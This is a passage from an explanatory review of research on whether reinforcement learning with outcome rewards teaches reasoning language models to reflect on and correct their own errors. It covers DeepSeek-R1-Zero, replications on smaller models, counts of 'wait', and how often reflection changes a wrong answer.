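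R1-Zero had no such fine-tuning, but its base model may still have learned from other models. DeepSeek reports that some web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To control for this, it ran an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. After about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. So accuracy can rise substantially even if the base model was never trained on a reasoning model's output. But DeepSeek gives no reflection counts for this experiment, so it is weaker evidence about where the checking came from.

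### Replications with smaller models

Researchers elsewhere soon repeated the method on smaller models. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The reward depended on the answer and the format. Average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89%, and responses grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 in the first 1,000 training steps.

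In one replication, words such as "check" and "verify" became more frequent gradually over the first 1,800 steps, with no sudden change. Some reflection was already visible by step 10, which suggests that the model could reflect when training began. The main run started from an instruction-tuned model, so it was not strictly zero-RL, but a run from the base model produced nearly identical training curves.

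Solvers of these puzzles may also backtrack without having made a mistake. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. A solver can suppose that Zoey is a knight, which makes Oliver a knave. But Oliver's statement would then be true, which is impossible for a knave, so the solver goes back and supposes that Zoey is a knave. This is a sound method, but a model that learns it has not necessarily learned to notice its own errors.

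Xie and colleagues also compared the rewards of responses with and without particular words. Responses containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" scored higher than those without them, but responses containing "recheck" scored lower. They suggest that "recheck" is a sign of uncertainty about the answer. The rare spelling "reevaluate" was also associated with lower scores. A missing hyphen is unlikely to affect reasoning, so these differences are weak evidence about whether the checks themselves help.

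#### Ten base models and one reward

In the broadest replication, *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They used another language model, GPT-4o, rather than word counts to identify behaviours in the responses to a set of olympiad problems. These behaviours included verification and backtracking, and the researchers defined backtracking as identifying an error and explicitly revising the method.

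The same reward affected models very differently. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%. In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, verification became about three to four times as common. Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B showed these behaviours from the start, and their frequency changed little. The two models' average accuracy on six benchmarks still rose by 15 and 16 percentage points, so large gains in accuracy do not require more reflection.

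In one example from Mistral-Small-24B, the trained model does seem to recover from an error. It substitutes its first solution into the original expression, finds that the solution fails a condition, tries another possibility and reaches the correct answer. It is unclear from the percentages how many of the labelled responses were like this.

GPT-4o's labels included behaviour that word counts missed. In DeepSeek-Math-7B, words such as "wait" and "recheck" stayed rare throughout training while the labelled behaviours increased. When Zeng and colleagues read the responses, they found checks that used none of the listed words, such as recalculating an intermediate result. But GPT-4o may also have overcounted these behaviours, because its instructions to "actively identify and emphasize" beneficial behaviours could lead it to include doubtful cases.

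They also fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short worked solutions before reinforcement learning, and it then developed less verification and backtracking under the same reward. This agrees with the theoretical results in the previous section, in which polished solutions do not teach a model to backtrack. In a related test, 4,000 steps of fine-tuning on a general-purpose dataset lowered the best average accuracy reached in reinforcement learning from 49.6% to 34.0%.

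#### Mathematics and programming

The kind of problem also matters. In *SRPO* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Kuaishou trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B first on mathematics and then on mathematics and programming together. The trained model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for DeepSeek's own zero-RL version of the same base model, which was trained for about ten times as many steps.

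Zhang and colleagues counted the responses that contained phrases of rechecking, hesitation or exploration, such as "double check", "wait" and "another approach". They saw little reflection early in training and a gradual rise afterwards. In a separate run, a model trained only on programming problems improved its programming scores but often wrote the solution directly, with little explicit reasoning. A model trained only on mathematics checked its steps carefully, and it also reasoned step by step in programming tasks. An outcome reward may thus encourage written checks only where they make a correct answer more likely. Alternatively, the base model may reflect less when it writes programs, which would leave the reward less to reinforce.

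### Zero-RL at a trillion parameters

The largest such experiment, *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), started from a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token. After a first stage of reinforcement learning with 16 answers per question, the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024. A version with 104 billion parameters reached about 72% after more training steps. Later stages raised the larger model's score further, but they are less informative about recovery because the developers fine-tuned the base model on the first-stage model's shortest correct answers, after removing redundant passages such as repeated checks.

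Tang and colleagues report that self-verification appeared spontaneously in the trillion-parameter model, but they give only selected examples and no counts. In their main example, the model calculates the volume of liquid in a cylindrical tank, compares the result with a known formula and reviews its integration. Both checks confirm an answer that was already right, so the example doesn't show the model correcting an error.

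For the 104-billion-parameter model, they had to add a hand-designed reward to encourage self-verification and a clear structure. They take this as evidence that scale makes such rewards unnecessary. It could also mean that an outcome reward is not enough for smaller models, which would support using recovery-aware rewards. They give no figures comparing the model with and without the extra reward, so the size of its effect is unknown.

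Growth in response length, which often accompanies reports of emerging reflection, is poor evidence of recovery. The model's responses grew longer even on easy questions that it already answered correctly. The training formula in the first stage gave longer correct answers more total weight, which favours length whether or not the extra text is useful. When the developers doubled the smaller model's response limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, its responses became nearly twice as long but earned only slightly more reward.

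They also measured the share of questions for which at least one of 1,024 answers was correct. This share rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept improving. They interpret this as the model first discovering new ways of solving problems and then using them more consistently. They did not measure recovery separately, but if it followed the same course, later training would mostly make existing recoveries more reliable.

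### What a training record can establish

The table lists what the main runs found about reflection.

| Starting model | Measure of reflection | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Total count of ten words | Up five- to sevenfold |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Frequency of individual words | Gradual rise |
| Mistral-Small-24B | GPT-4o labels | Nearly 0% to about 50% of responses |
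| Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4o labels | Little change from a high start |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Responses with listed phrases | Gradual rise from a low start |
| Trillion-parameter Ling-2.5 | Selected examples | No count |

Together, these runs are good evidence that reflection can become much more common under an outcome reward, without fine-tuning on worked examples of it. The result for Mistral-Small-24B is the clearest, because the measurements start close to zero and do not depend on a list of words.

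None of the reports gives figures comparing an outcome reward with a process or recovery-aware reward on the same base model. A model that reached 77.9% on AIME with an outcome reward might have scored higher, or reached the same score with less training, if it had also been rewarded for corrections. The reports also don't isolate the effect of reflection on accuracy, which would require recording the model's answer before and after each check and counting the changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Other studies have made such counts and found that reflection seldom changes the answer.

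The models' behavior before training is often uncertain too. The count of reflective words in DeepSeek's model rose five- to sevenfold, so the base model must have used some already, but the report does not show how often it used them to correct an error. The two results for Qwen2.5-32B disagree about whether it reflected much before training. The studies used different prompts, problems and measures, so either description could be right for its own setting.

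## What models could already do before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek did not publish how often R1-Zero's base model corrected itself before reinforcement learning, but other researchers have since examined base models, including DeepSeek's. Their results bear on whether reinforcement learning gives a model a new ability to recover from errors, or whether the base model already recovers occasionally and reinforcement learning makes this more frequent or better timed.

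The two accounts differ mainly in how common the behaviour was before reinforcement learning. Most of the evidence favours selection and sharpening, but much of it concerns reflective words, which are easier to count than recoveries.

### Reflection in DeepSeek's base model

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 questions from the MATH training set, using R1-Zero's prompt. The model already reflected on its work in some responses. In one, about the first 15 rows of Pascal's triangle, it starts a calculation, breaks off with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then writes a correct formula. This is backtracking, though the model had not yet written anything wrong. In another, it finds that an equation has no valid solution and proposes to look for an error.

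To count such cases, they combined a list of phrases, such as "recheck" and "think again", with classifications by another language model, GPT-4o-mini. A question counted as showing reflection if at least one of eight responses did. This makes reflection look more common than it is in single responses. If 5% of responses contained it, about a third of questions would count. The list leaves out "wait", the word whose sudden rise DeepSeek reported, because it produced too many false positives. The counts therefore cannot show how often the base model wrote it.

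Liu and colleagues also tested whether R1-Zero's responses were more accurate when they included reflection. They took questions on which the model had reflected at least once, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate.

This comparison controls for the question but not for how well each attempt was going. If R1-Zero rechecks mostly when an attempt is going badly, reflective responses could be no more accurate than the others even if rechecking corrected many of them. The result is therefore good evidence against treating reflection as a sign of a correct answer, but weaker evidence that reflection does not help.

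#### A bias that lengthens wrong answers

Liu and colleagues also argue that some of the growth in response length is an accidental effect of GRPO. The full GRPO formula divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Each token receives a push of −0.0029 if the answer is 200 tokens long, but only −0.00029 if it is 2,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages the tokens of long wrong answers less than those of short ones. Among correct answers, it favors short ones, because each of their tokens receives a larger positive push.

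Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by response length or by the group's standard deviation. When the small base model Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained with each version, its responses grew longer as the reward rose. With ordinary GRPO, they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter. Five popular implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, had the same length bias as ordinary GRPO.

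It is less clear how much the bias affected R1-Zero. Its wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters and its right ones 4,965, a ratio of 1.65. The base model's answers were far shorter, but the ratio was almost the same, at 1.67, so the averages do not show that training lengthened wrong answers proportionally more than right ones. Wrong answers may be longer in both models because they come from harder questions, as Liu and colleagues suggest.

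### Self-correction during pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) looked for correction much earlier in training. It tested 40 checkpoints, or copies saved during training, of the OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The tasks covered mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. For most of them, a stronger model introduced small errors into a correct chain of reasoning so that it led to a wrong answer. The researchers gave each checkpoint this faulty reasoning, usually followed by "Wait,", and let it continue.

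In 231 of the 240 combinations of 40 checkpoints and six task sets, the checkpoint reached the right answer at least once despite the planted error. This is a weak test, since a single success was enough and one set contained 8,223 problems. More informatively, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in pretraining, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.84 across the six sets.

The models found it harder to correct their own errors. For this test, Essential AI used only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly, and gave each checkpoint its own failed reasoning. The models corrected at least one error in 154 of the 240 combinations. Checkpoints with more pretraining acknowledged mistakes more often but were not correspondingly better at correcting them. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the correlation with pretraining computation was 0.75 for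 acknowledging an error and only 0.26 for reaching the right answer. The selection of questions probably explains some of the difference, because many of those left were problems the models could not solve at all.

#### What the added "wait" contributed

The researchers supplied the "Wait,", whereas in reinforcement learning the model must produce such a turn itself. Essential AI examined its effect by comparing three endings to the faulty reasoning: nothing, "Wait,", and "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy was lowest with nothing and highest with the full admission. The result for "Wait," fell between them and fitted a simple formula:

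accuracy = e × A + (1 − e) × B

Here e is the share of responses that acknowledge an error, A is the accuracy after the full admission, and B is the rate of right answers without an acknowledgement when the researchers add nothing. Adding "Wait," therefore helped when the model then acknowledged an error, and made little difference otherwise. The share e rose as pretraining continued.

Checkpoints also became better at overcoming planted errors when the researchers added nothing, usually reaching the right answer without mentioning the error. Essential AI calls this implicit reflection, but its definition includes every right answer that lacks an explicit acknowledgement of the error, even if the model ignored the faulty lines and solved the problem from scratch.

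These tests show that a partly pretrained model can sometimes finish a recovery once someone has set it up to do so. They do not measure how often the model would start one unprompted, which is the rate GRPO depends on.

### Why the same training helped one model more than another

If reinforcement learning mostly amplifies behaviors a model already has, models that start with different behaviors should respond differently to the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

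Two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, both scored poorly at first. After 250 steps of the same training, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already verified its work and backtracked considerably more often than Llama. Size alone did not close this gap, since the larger Llama-3.1-70B still backtracked little.

This comparison doesn't show whether the habits caused the difference, because the two models differ in many other ways. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's habits directly. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on Countdown solutions written by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had instructed to include particular behaviours. When those solutions included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen did during reinforcement learning.

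Two further tests checked whether Llama's gains came from seeing correct solutions or writing longer responses, rather than from the behaviours themselves. Another copy of Llama, fine-tuned only on examples that contained the behaviours but had wrong answers, did just as well after reinforcement learning. Copies fine-tuned on empty reasoning or on placeholder text of matching length stayed at roughly 30–35%. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped trying the behaviours.

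When the examples contained four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but reduced setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Unmodified Qwen later replaced written verification with trying one combination after another without comment. The reward evidently reinforced the search more than the accompanying text.

In Countdown, though, as in the knights-and-knaves puzzles, a model can backtrack without having made a mistake. A model that tries 8 × 35, gets 280 and rejects it as too high has only ruled out a candidate. The experiment shows that a habit of trying again makes this reward more effective, but it doesn't show that the model learned to find errors in its own arithmetic.

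#### Putting the habit into pretraining data

Examples from Countdown might teach a habit useful only in Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also trained Llama on more general material. They selected one set of mathematical web documents that showed the four behaviours and a control set that showed almost none, then used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both in the same format, at 8.3 million tokens each. Llama again matched Qwen under reinforcement learning after training on the first set, but improved only a little after training on the control set.

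Liu and colleagues found that further pretraining on mathematics also helped Llama-3.2-3B, even when the material was not selected for reflection. The model averaged 6.8% on five mathematics benchmarks when reinforcement learning was applied directly. It reached 14.8% when it was first pretrained further on mathematical web pages, and 20.7% when a second round on questions joined to their answers was added. These benchmarks require more mathematical knowledge than Countdown does, so a base model may respond poorly to training on ordinary mathematics both because it lacks knowledge and because it never backtracks.

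### Where "wait" comes from

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. They sampled solutions to MATH500 problems and counted how often each model wrote the word per 1,000 tokens, treating a rate below 0.05 as near absence. Their survey covers 120 released or final models.

Eighteen zero-RL runs started from nine base models that almost never used the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across these runs, but "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of them. After Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project outside DeepSeek, trained Qwen2.5-32B, the word appeared four times in about 2.4 million tokens. In the runs that Kou and colleagues trained themselves, no similar phrase, such as "hmm" or "hold on", replaced it.

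| Starting model | Training | MATH500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Zero-RL by Open-Reasoner-Zero | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zero-RL by Kou and colleagues | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL by General-Reasoner | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
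| OLMo-3 7B, after pretraining | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, final base model | Zero-RL by its developer | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B | Zero-RL by its developer | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |

A base model's score depends heavily on the prompt, so part of a large accuracy gain may come from learning to answer in the required format. This is why the table gives two starting scores for Qwen2.5-32B and a third evaluation in the same study gives 50.4%. Liu and colleagues found an extreme case in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 69.0% on MATH500 when given only the question and 0.0% with R1-Zero's prompt. The median gain of 42.9 points is therefore a poor measure of how much the models' reasoning improved, though this does not weaken the finding about "wait".

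Kou and colleagues excluded runs whose published accuracy they could not approximately reproduce, a rule they added after seeing some early results. Including those runs changes the result little, from 17 of 18 to 22 of 23.

#### Mid-training and distillation

The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from every stage of OLMo-3's training, so it is possible to trace when the model began using "Wait" regularly. The word was nearly absent throughout pretraining but appeared about four times per 1,000 tokens after mid-training, whose data included reasoning texts. A panel of annotators judged 15 of 27 sampled uses to be reflective.

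Fine-tuning on such texts has a similar effect. Of 14 models that developers fine-tuned in this way from base models that did not use "wait", 13 came to use it often. The exception opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. Qwen2.5-32B acquired "wait" through distillation from DeepSeek-R1 but not through zero-RL, although accuracy ended near 90% both times.

#### Training can multiply the word or erase it

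When a base model already used "wait", reinforcement learning could make the word more or less frequent, depending on the details of training. In the developer's run from OLMo-3, the rate of "wait" rose from about 5 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17 and ended near 13. Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. After 400 steps, the rate had fallen to 0.81 times its starting value, while in the developer's run it had risen to 1.58 times by the same step.

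In another experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to use "wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions with sentences that began "Wait,". It then used the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word no longer appeared in a sample of three million tokens, although they had predicted that it would become more common. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Many of the fine-tuned model's responses had exceeded the length limit and received no reward, so the training might have favoured shorter responses. But "wait" also disappeared when they repeated the experiment with a much higher limit.

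This seems to conflict with the Countdown experiments, in which reinforcement learning strengthened the backtracking that fine-tuning had introduced. The fine-tuning examples may explain the difference. Gandhi and colleagues' examples demonstrated abandoning one attempt and trying another, which is useful in Countdown. Kou and colleagues used short correct solutions with "Wait," as a sentence opener. When they planted the neutral opener "Next," instead, reinforcement learning removed most of that too. An outcome reward gives the model no incentive to keep an opener that does not improve the answer.

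### A word is not the behaviour

Kou and colleagues state that they measure use of the word "wait", not reflection itself, and that a model can reflect without writing the word. One of their 17 runs, Zeng and colleagues' run from Mistral-Small-24B, is an example. GPT-4o's labels showed verification and backtracking rising from almost nothing in that run, but Kou and colleagues found only seven matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens from the trained model. The few genuine uses all came after the final answer.

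The model may check its work using different words, or GPT-4o may have overcounted. Kou and colleagues tested two other language models as judges against a panel of annotators, using 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and late in reinforcement learning. The panel's labels implied that the share of sentences revising earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it counted many base-model sentences as revisions when the panel did not. The other judge's labels showed a rise from 1.5% to 12.9%, close to the panel's result.

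The panel's later figure rests on so few sentences that its 95% interval runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. But it is direct evidence that revision, and not only the word, became more common in that run. Reinforcement learning may likewise have greatly increased checking in the Mistral model from a very low starting rate, and counting "wait" would miss that increase.

### Whether the alarm follows real errors

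A model could write "wait" more often without getting better at noticing mistakes. To test for this, Kou and colleagues had the model continue two versions of each partial solution, one with correct steps and one with an added arithmetic error. They recorded whether a revision marker, such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually", appeared within the model's next two sentences.

A marker after an error is a hit, and a marker after correct steps is a false alarm. A model that wrote "wait" after everything would have a perfect hit rate, so the two rates must be considered together. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, does this with two numbers:

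d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the markers separate errors from correct steps. It is zero when markers are equally common after both. The criterion, c, measures how readily the model produces a marker, and is positive when it produces few and negative when it produces many.

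During the developer's zero-RL training of OLMo-3, sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.57 to 1.09 and the response criterion (c) fell from 0.11 to −0.24. The false alarm rate rose from 34.7% to 37.8%. These values imply that the hit rate rose from about 57% to about 78%.

The markers became better at separating errors from correct steps, contrary to Kou and colleagues' prediction that "wait" would lose its connection with errors. If the model had only become more liberal, with d′ still at 0.57, the same fall in c would have raised hits to about 70% and false alarms to about 48%. Hits rose more than that, and false alarms rose much less. For "wait" alone, hits rose from 47.1% to 73.7% and false alarms from 19.9% to 25.4%.

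Most markers such as "wait" in an ordinary solution could still be false alarms. Half of the partial solutions in the test contained an error. If only 5% of steps in an ordinary solution were wrong, the share of markers that followed an error would rise from about 8% before training to about 10% after it.

The improvement was smaller or absent when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on reasoning texts. In OLMo-3 Think, d′ rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter version and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Fine-tuning may already have taught those models much of what the zero-RL model learned from the reward. The test measures error detection but not repair, and it uses only planted arithmetic errors. Each result comes from a single training run.

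### Whether training extends what a model can solve

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model could not. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a base model solves a question in 2% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. For questions like this, training that raised the single-attempt rate from 2% to 60% would raise pass@128 only from 92% to nearly 100%, although users would notice a large improvement.

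Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that existing training mostly makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. According to the summary of their findings in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025), trained models outperform their base models when both get only a few attempts at each problem, but the advantage shrinks as the number of attempts grows. The main reply comes from studies of problems that base models rarely solve. *ProRL* (2025) reports large gains on synthetic reasoning tasks after prolonged training, and Yuan and colleagues (2025) report that trained models could combine functions in ways that the base model could not.

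Zhang and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement by studying models whose entire training they controlled. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them with GRPO on problems of various lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if the steps were also right.

On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved single attempts but not pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by as much as 42% when the training problems were slightly beyond what the base model had mastered, but not when they were far too hard. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations also helped with problems of 15 to 20. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about the problems they studied.

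The gains still depended on pretraining. Another experiment tested the model on problems in a setting that was rare in pretraining, such as a school instead of a zoo. When that setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning did not extend the model's skills to it. At 1% it did, even for problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had needed only two. The model could combine simple skills into longer solutions, but it needed enough simple examples from that setting in pretraining.

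Mid-training supplied some of those pieces more efficiently. With the same amount of computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as the final answer also raised single-attempt accuracy by 4–5% on problems of 15 to 20 operations. However, an exact checker scored those steps, and such checkers are seldom available for real problems.

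Zhang and colleagues did not measure error recovery, and their models are tiny. If recovery behaves like the skills they studied, rewarding only the final answer could teach a model new ways to combine checking its work, going back to an earlier step and recalculating, as long as it could already do each of these occasionally.

### Invented, or selected and sharpened

General-Reasoner's run from Qwen3-4B is the best candidate for a habit invented during reinforcement learning, but even this looks more like selection of a very rare existing habit. In that run, "wait" went from near absence to regular use, mostly in apparent self-corrections. The base model had written the word once in 434,190 tokens, or in about one answer in 700 if its answers averaged 600 tokens. At that rate, training on 10,000 questions with 16 answers each would produce the word more than 200 times even if the reward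 had no effect. Kou and colleagues suspect that the base model had learned it from reasoning texts in its pretraining data.

A habit that is rare before training may still fail to develop. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also used "wait" very occasionally before training, but then stopped using it altogether. Whether such a rare word appears in the better answers is partly luck.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero seems to be one of the models that already had the habit, since its base model reflected and at least sometimes wrote "wait". We don't know how common the habit was, because Liu and colleagues left "wait" out of their counts and Kou and colleagues did not test that model. The increase in reflective words during R1-Zero's training is therefore better evidence that training amplified an existing habit than that it created a new ability. Amplification can still involve learning. In OLMo-3, rewarding final answers made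 revision markers better indicators of errors as well as more frequent.

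## How often reflection changes a wrong answer in transcripts

A revision marker that follows a real error helps only if the model then corrects it. Most counts of changed answers in transcripts show few corrections after the model first states an answer. These counts exclude corrections made before that point, and they are low partly because good models have few wrong answers to correct.

### Successive answers in eight models

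In *First Try Matters* (2025), Kang, Deng and colleagues examined eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, Olympiad Bench and MATH500. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read the solutions and listed every line that gave a candidate answer, right or wrong. Human annotators checked 426 of these candidates, from 100 solutions, and accepted 94%.

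The study counts the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections either kept a right answer right or repeated the same wrong answer. In most cases, less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one.

Kang and colleagues report that the text after the first candidate answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of a model's tokens, although the averages in their detailed results imply a range of about 15% to 41%. This text raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected most on the easiest problems. Magistral-Small, for example, gave an average of 9.3 candidate answers per solution on MATH500, the easiest benchmark, and 3.9 on AIME 2024.

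### How many errors there were to correct

The 2% figure is a share of all reflections, and most reflections follow an answer that is already right, so even a model that corrects every error could have a figure almost as low. Suppose a model gives five candidate answers in each of 100 solutions, which makes 400 reflections. If 90 of its first answers are right and it corrects the other 10 immediately, 10 of the 400 reflections (2.5%) are corrections.

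A more informative measure is the share of wrong first answers that reflection corrected, after subtracting the right answers it made wrong. The table gives this share for DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, calculated from its published accuracies. The last column shows what share of reflections would be corrections if the model corrected every wrong first answer once.

| Benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers repaired (net) | Corrective share if all were fixed |
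|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% | 0.9% |
| AMC | 96.4% | 95.8% | −17% | 0.9% |
| Olympiad Bench | 78.4% | 82.6% | 19% | 5.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 89.6% | 90.0% | 4% | 3.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 85.8% | 86.2% | 3% | 7.2% |

The corrective share could have reached at most about 3.8% over all 3,427 solutions, so a rate near 2% is not as poor as it seems. Even so, reflection corrected only a net 12% or so of this model's wrong first answers, and the great majority stayed wrong. These accuracies give only the total effect of checking (S − p in the earlier theoretical calculation), not q, r and h separately.

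Reflection corrected a larger share of wrong answers on MATH500 than on AIME 2024. For one model, it cut the number of wrong answers from 24 to 8 out of 500 on MATH500, but only from about 100 to 96 out of 960 on AIME 2024. The other seven models show the same pattern, with net repair rates of roughly 30% to 67% on MATH500 and at most 9% on AIME 2024. Wrong first answers to easy problems may often be slips that the model can catch on a second look, whereas on hard problems it may not have a correct method.

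However, part of the contrast could come from errors in extracting the answers. If gpt-oss-120b extracted an intermediate result as an answer, the solution would appear to contain an error followed by a correction. The human annotators rejected about 6% of the extracted candidates, and only 4.8% of this model's first answers on MATH500 were wrong. Such extraction errors are also more likely on MATH500 than on AIME, because MATH500 answers include fractions and algebraic expressions, while AIME answers are always whole numbers.

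### Repairs made before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' method cannot detect a correction made before the first candidate answer. In the example of the baker's rolls, the model writes that 29 rolls are left before it corrects its mistake, so the correction would count. If it had written "wait" immediately after the false product, 6 × 24 = 124, and corrected it there, its first candidate answer would have been 49, and the study would have recorded a right first answer and no correction.

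On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote an average of 9,232 tokens before its first candidate answer and 3,450 after it, which leaves plenty of room to correct errors before stating an answer. A model can therefore recover from errors often and still have a high rate of right first answers. The results support the conclusion that models seldom change an answer once they have stated it, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

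The survey is also weak evidence of what an outcome reward teaches, because it mixes two kinds of training. Developers trained four of the models with reinforcement learning and the other four by distillation. Reflection after the first answer added an average of 2.5 points in the first group and 2.7 in the second. The groups differ in model size and starting model, so the similar gains do not show that the two methods have the same effect.

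### What reinforcement learning changed

Kang and colleagues tested the effect of reinforcement learning more directly, though on a smaller scale, by comparing two models before and after it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, MiroMind-M1-RL-7B, better first answers contributed 7.7 points to the gain in accuracy and later reflection contributed 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter version, first answers contributed 4.6 points and reflection 0.3. Both models had already learned to write long, reflective solutions through fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning began.

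Reinforcement learning evidently did little to increase the number of wrong first answers that later reflection corrected. It may still have increased the share corrected, because fewer first answers were wrong. For example, if reflection added 3.0 percentage points of accuracy when 40% of first answers were wrong, and 3.1 points when 32.3% were, the net share corrected would have risen from 7.5% to 9.6%. Better recovery earlier in the solution could also explain some of the improvement in first answers.

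### Training on more reflection

If later reflection changes so little, why do models improve when they train on solutions full of it? To investigate, Kang and colleagues collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six versions of each solution, cutting it after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and had the original model write a final answer from each cut. This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each. The set with the shortest solutions covered 6,754 questions, and the set with the longest covered 3,405.

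They then fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. With Qwen3-8B's solutions, training on six candidate answers instead of one raised accuracy by an average of 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and later reflection for 0.3, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per solution. With DeepSeek-R1's solutions, better first answers accounted for 2.65 points and later reflection for 1.15.

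Kang and colleagues suggest that longer solutions expose a model to more ways of solving each problem. But the experiment is a weak test of whether examples can teach correction. All the shortened solutions reached the right answer, even those cut after the first candidate answer, so the training sets cannot have contained many corrections to imitate.

In a second experiment addressing this gap, the researchers collected two Qwen3-8B solutions to each of about 6,000 problems, one that corrected a wrong answer and one whose candidate answers were all right. They varied the proportion of corrective solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. When a fine-tuned Llama model gave a wrong candidate answer, its next candidate was right 5.0% of the time after training on no corrective solutions and 5.3% after training on only corrective ones. For Qwen, the figures were 4.1% and 3.6%. Imitating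 successful corrections did not make these models better at correcting themselves, but the experiment did not test the effect of rewarding corrections.

### Checks after the answer and changes of approach

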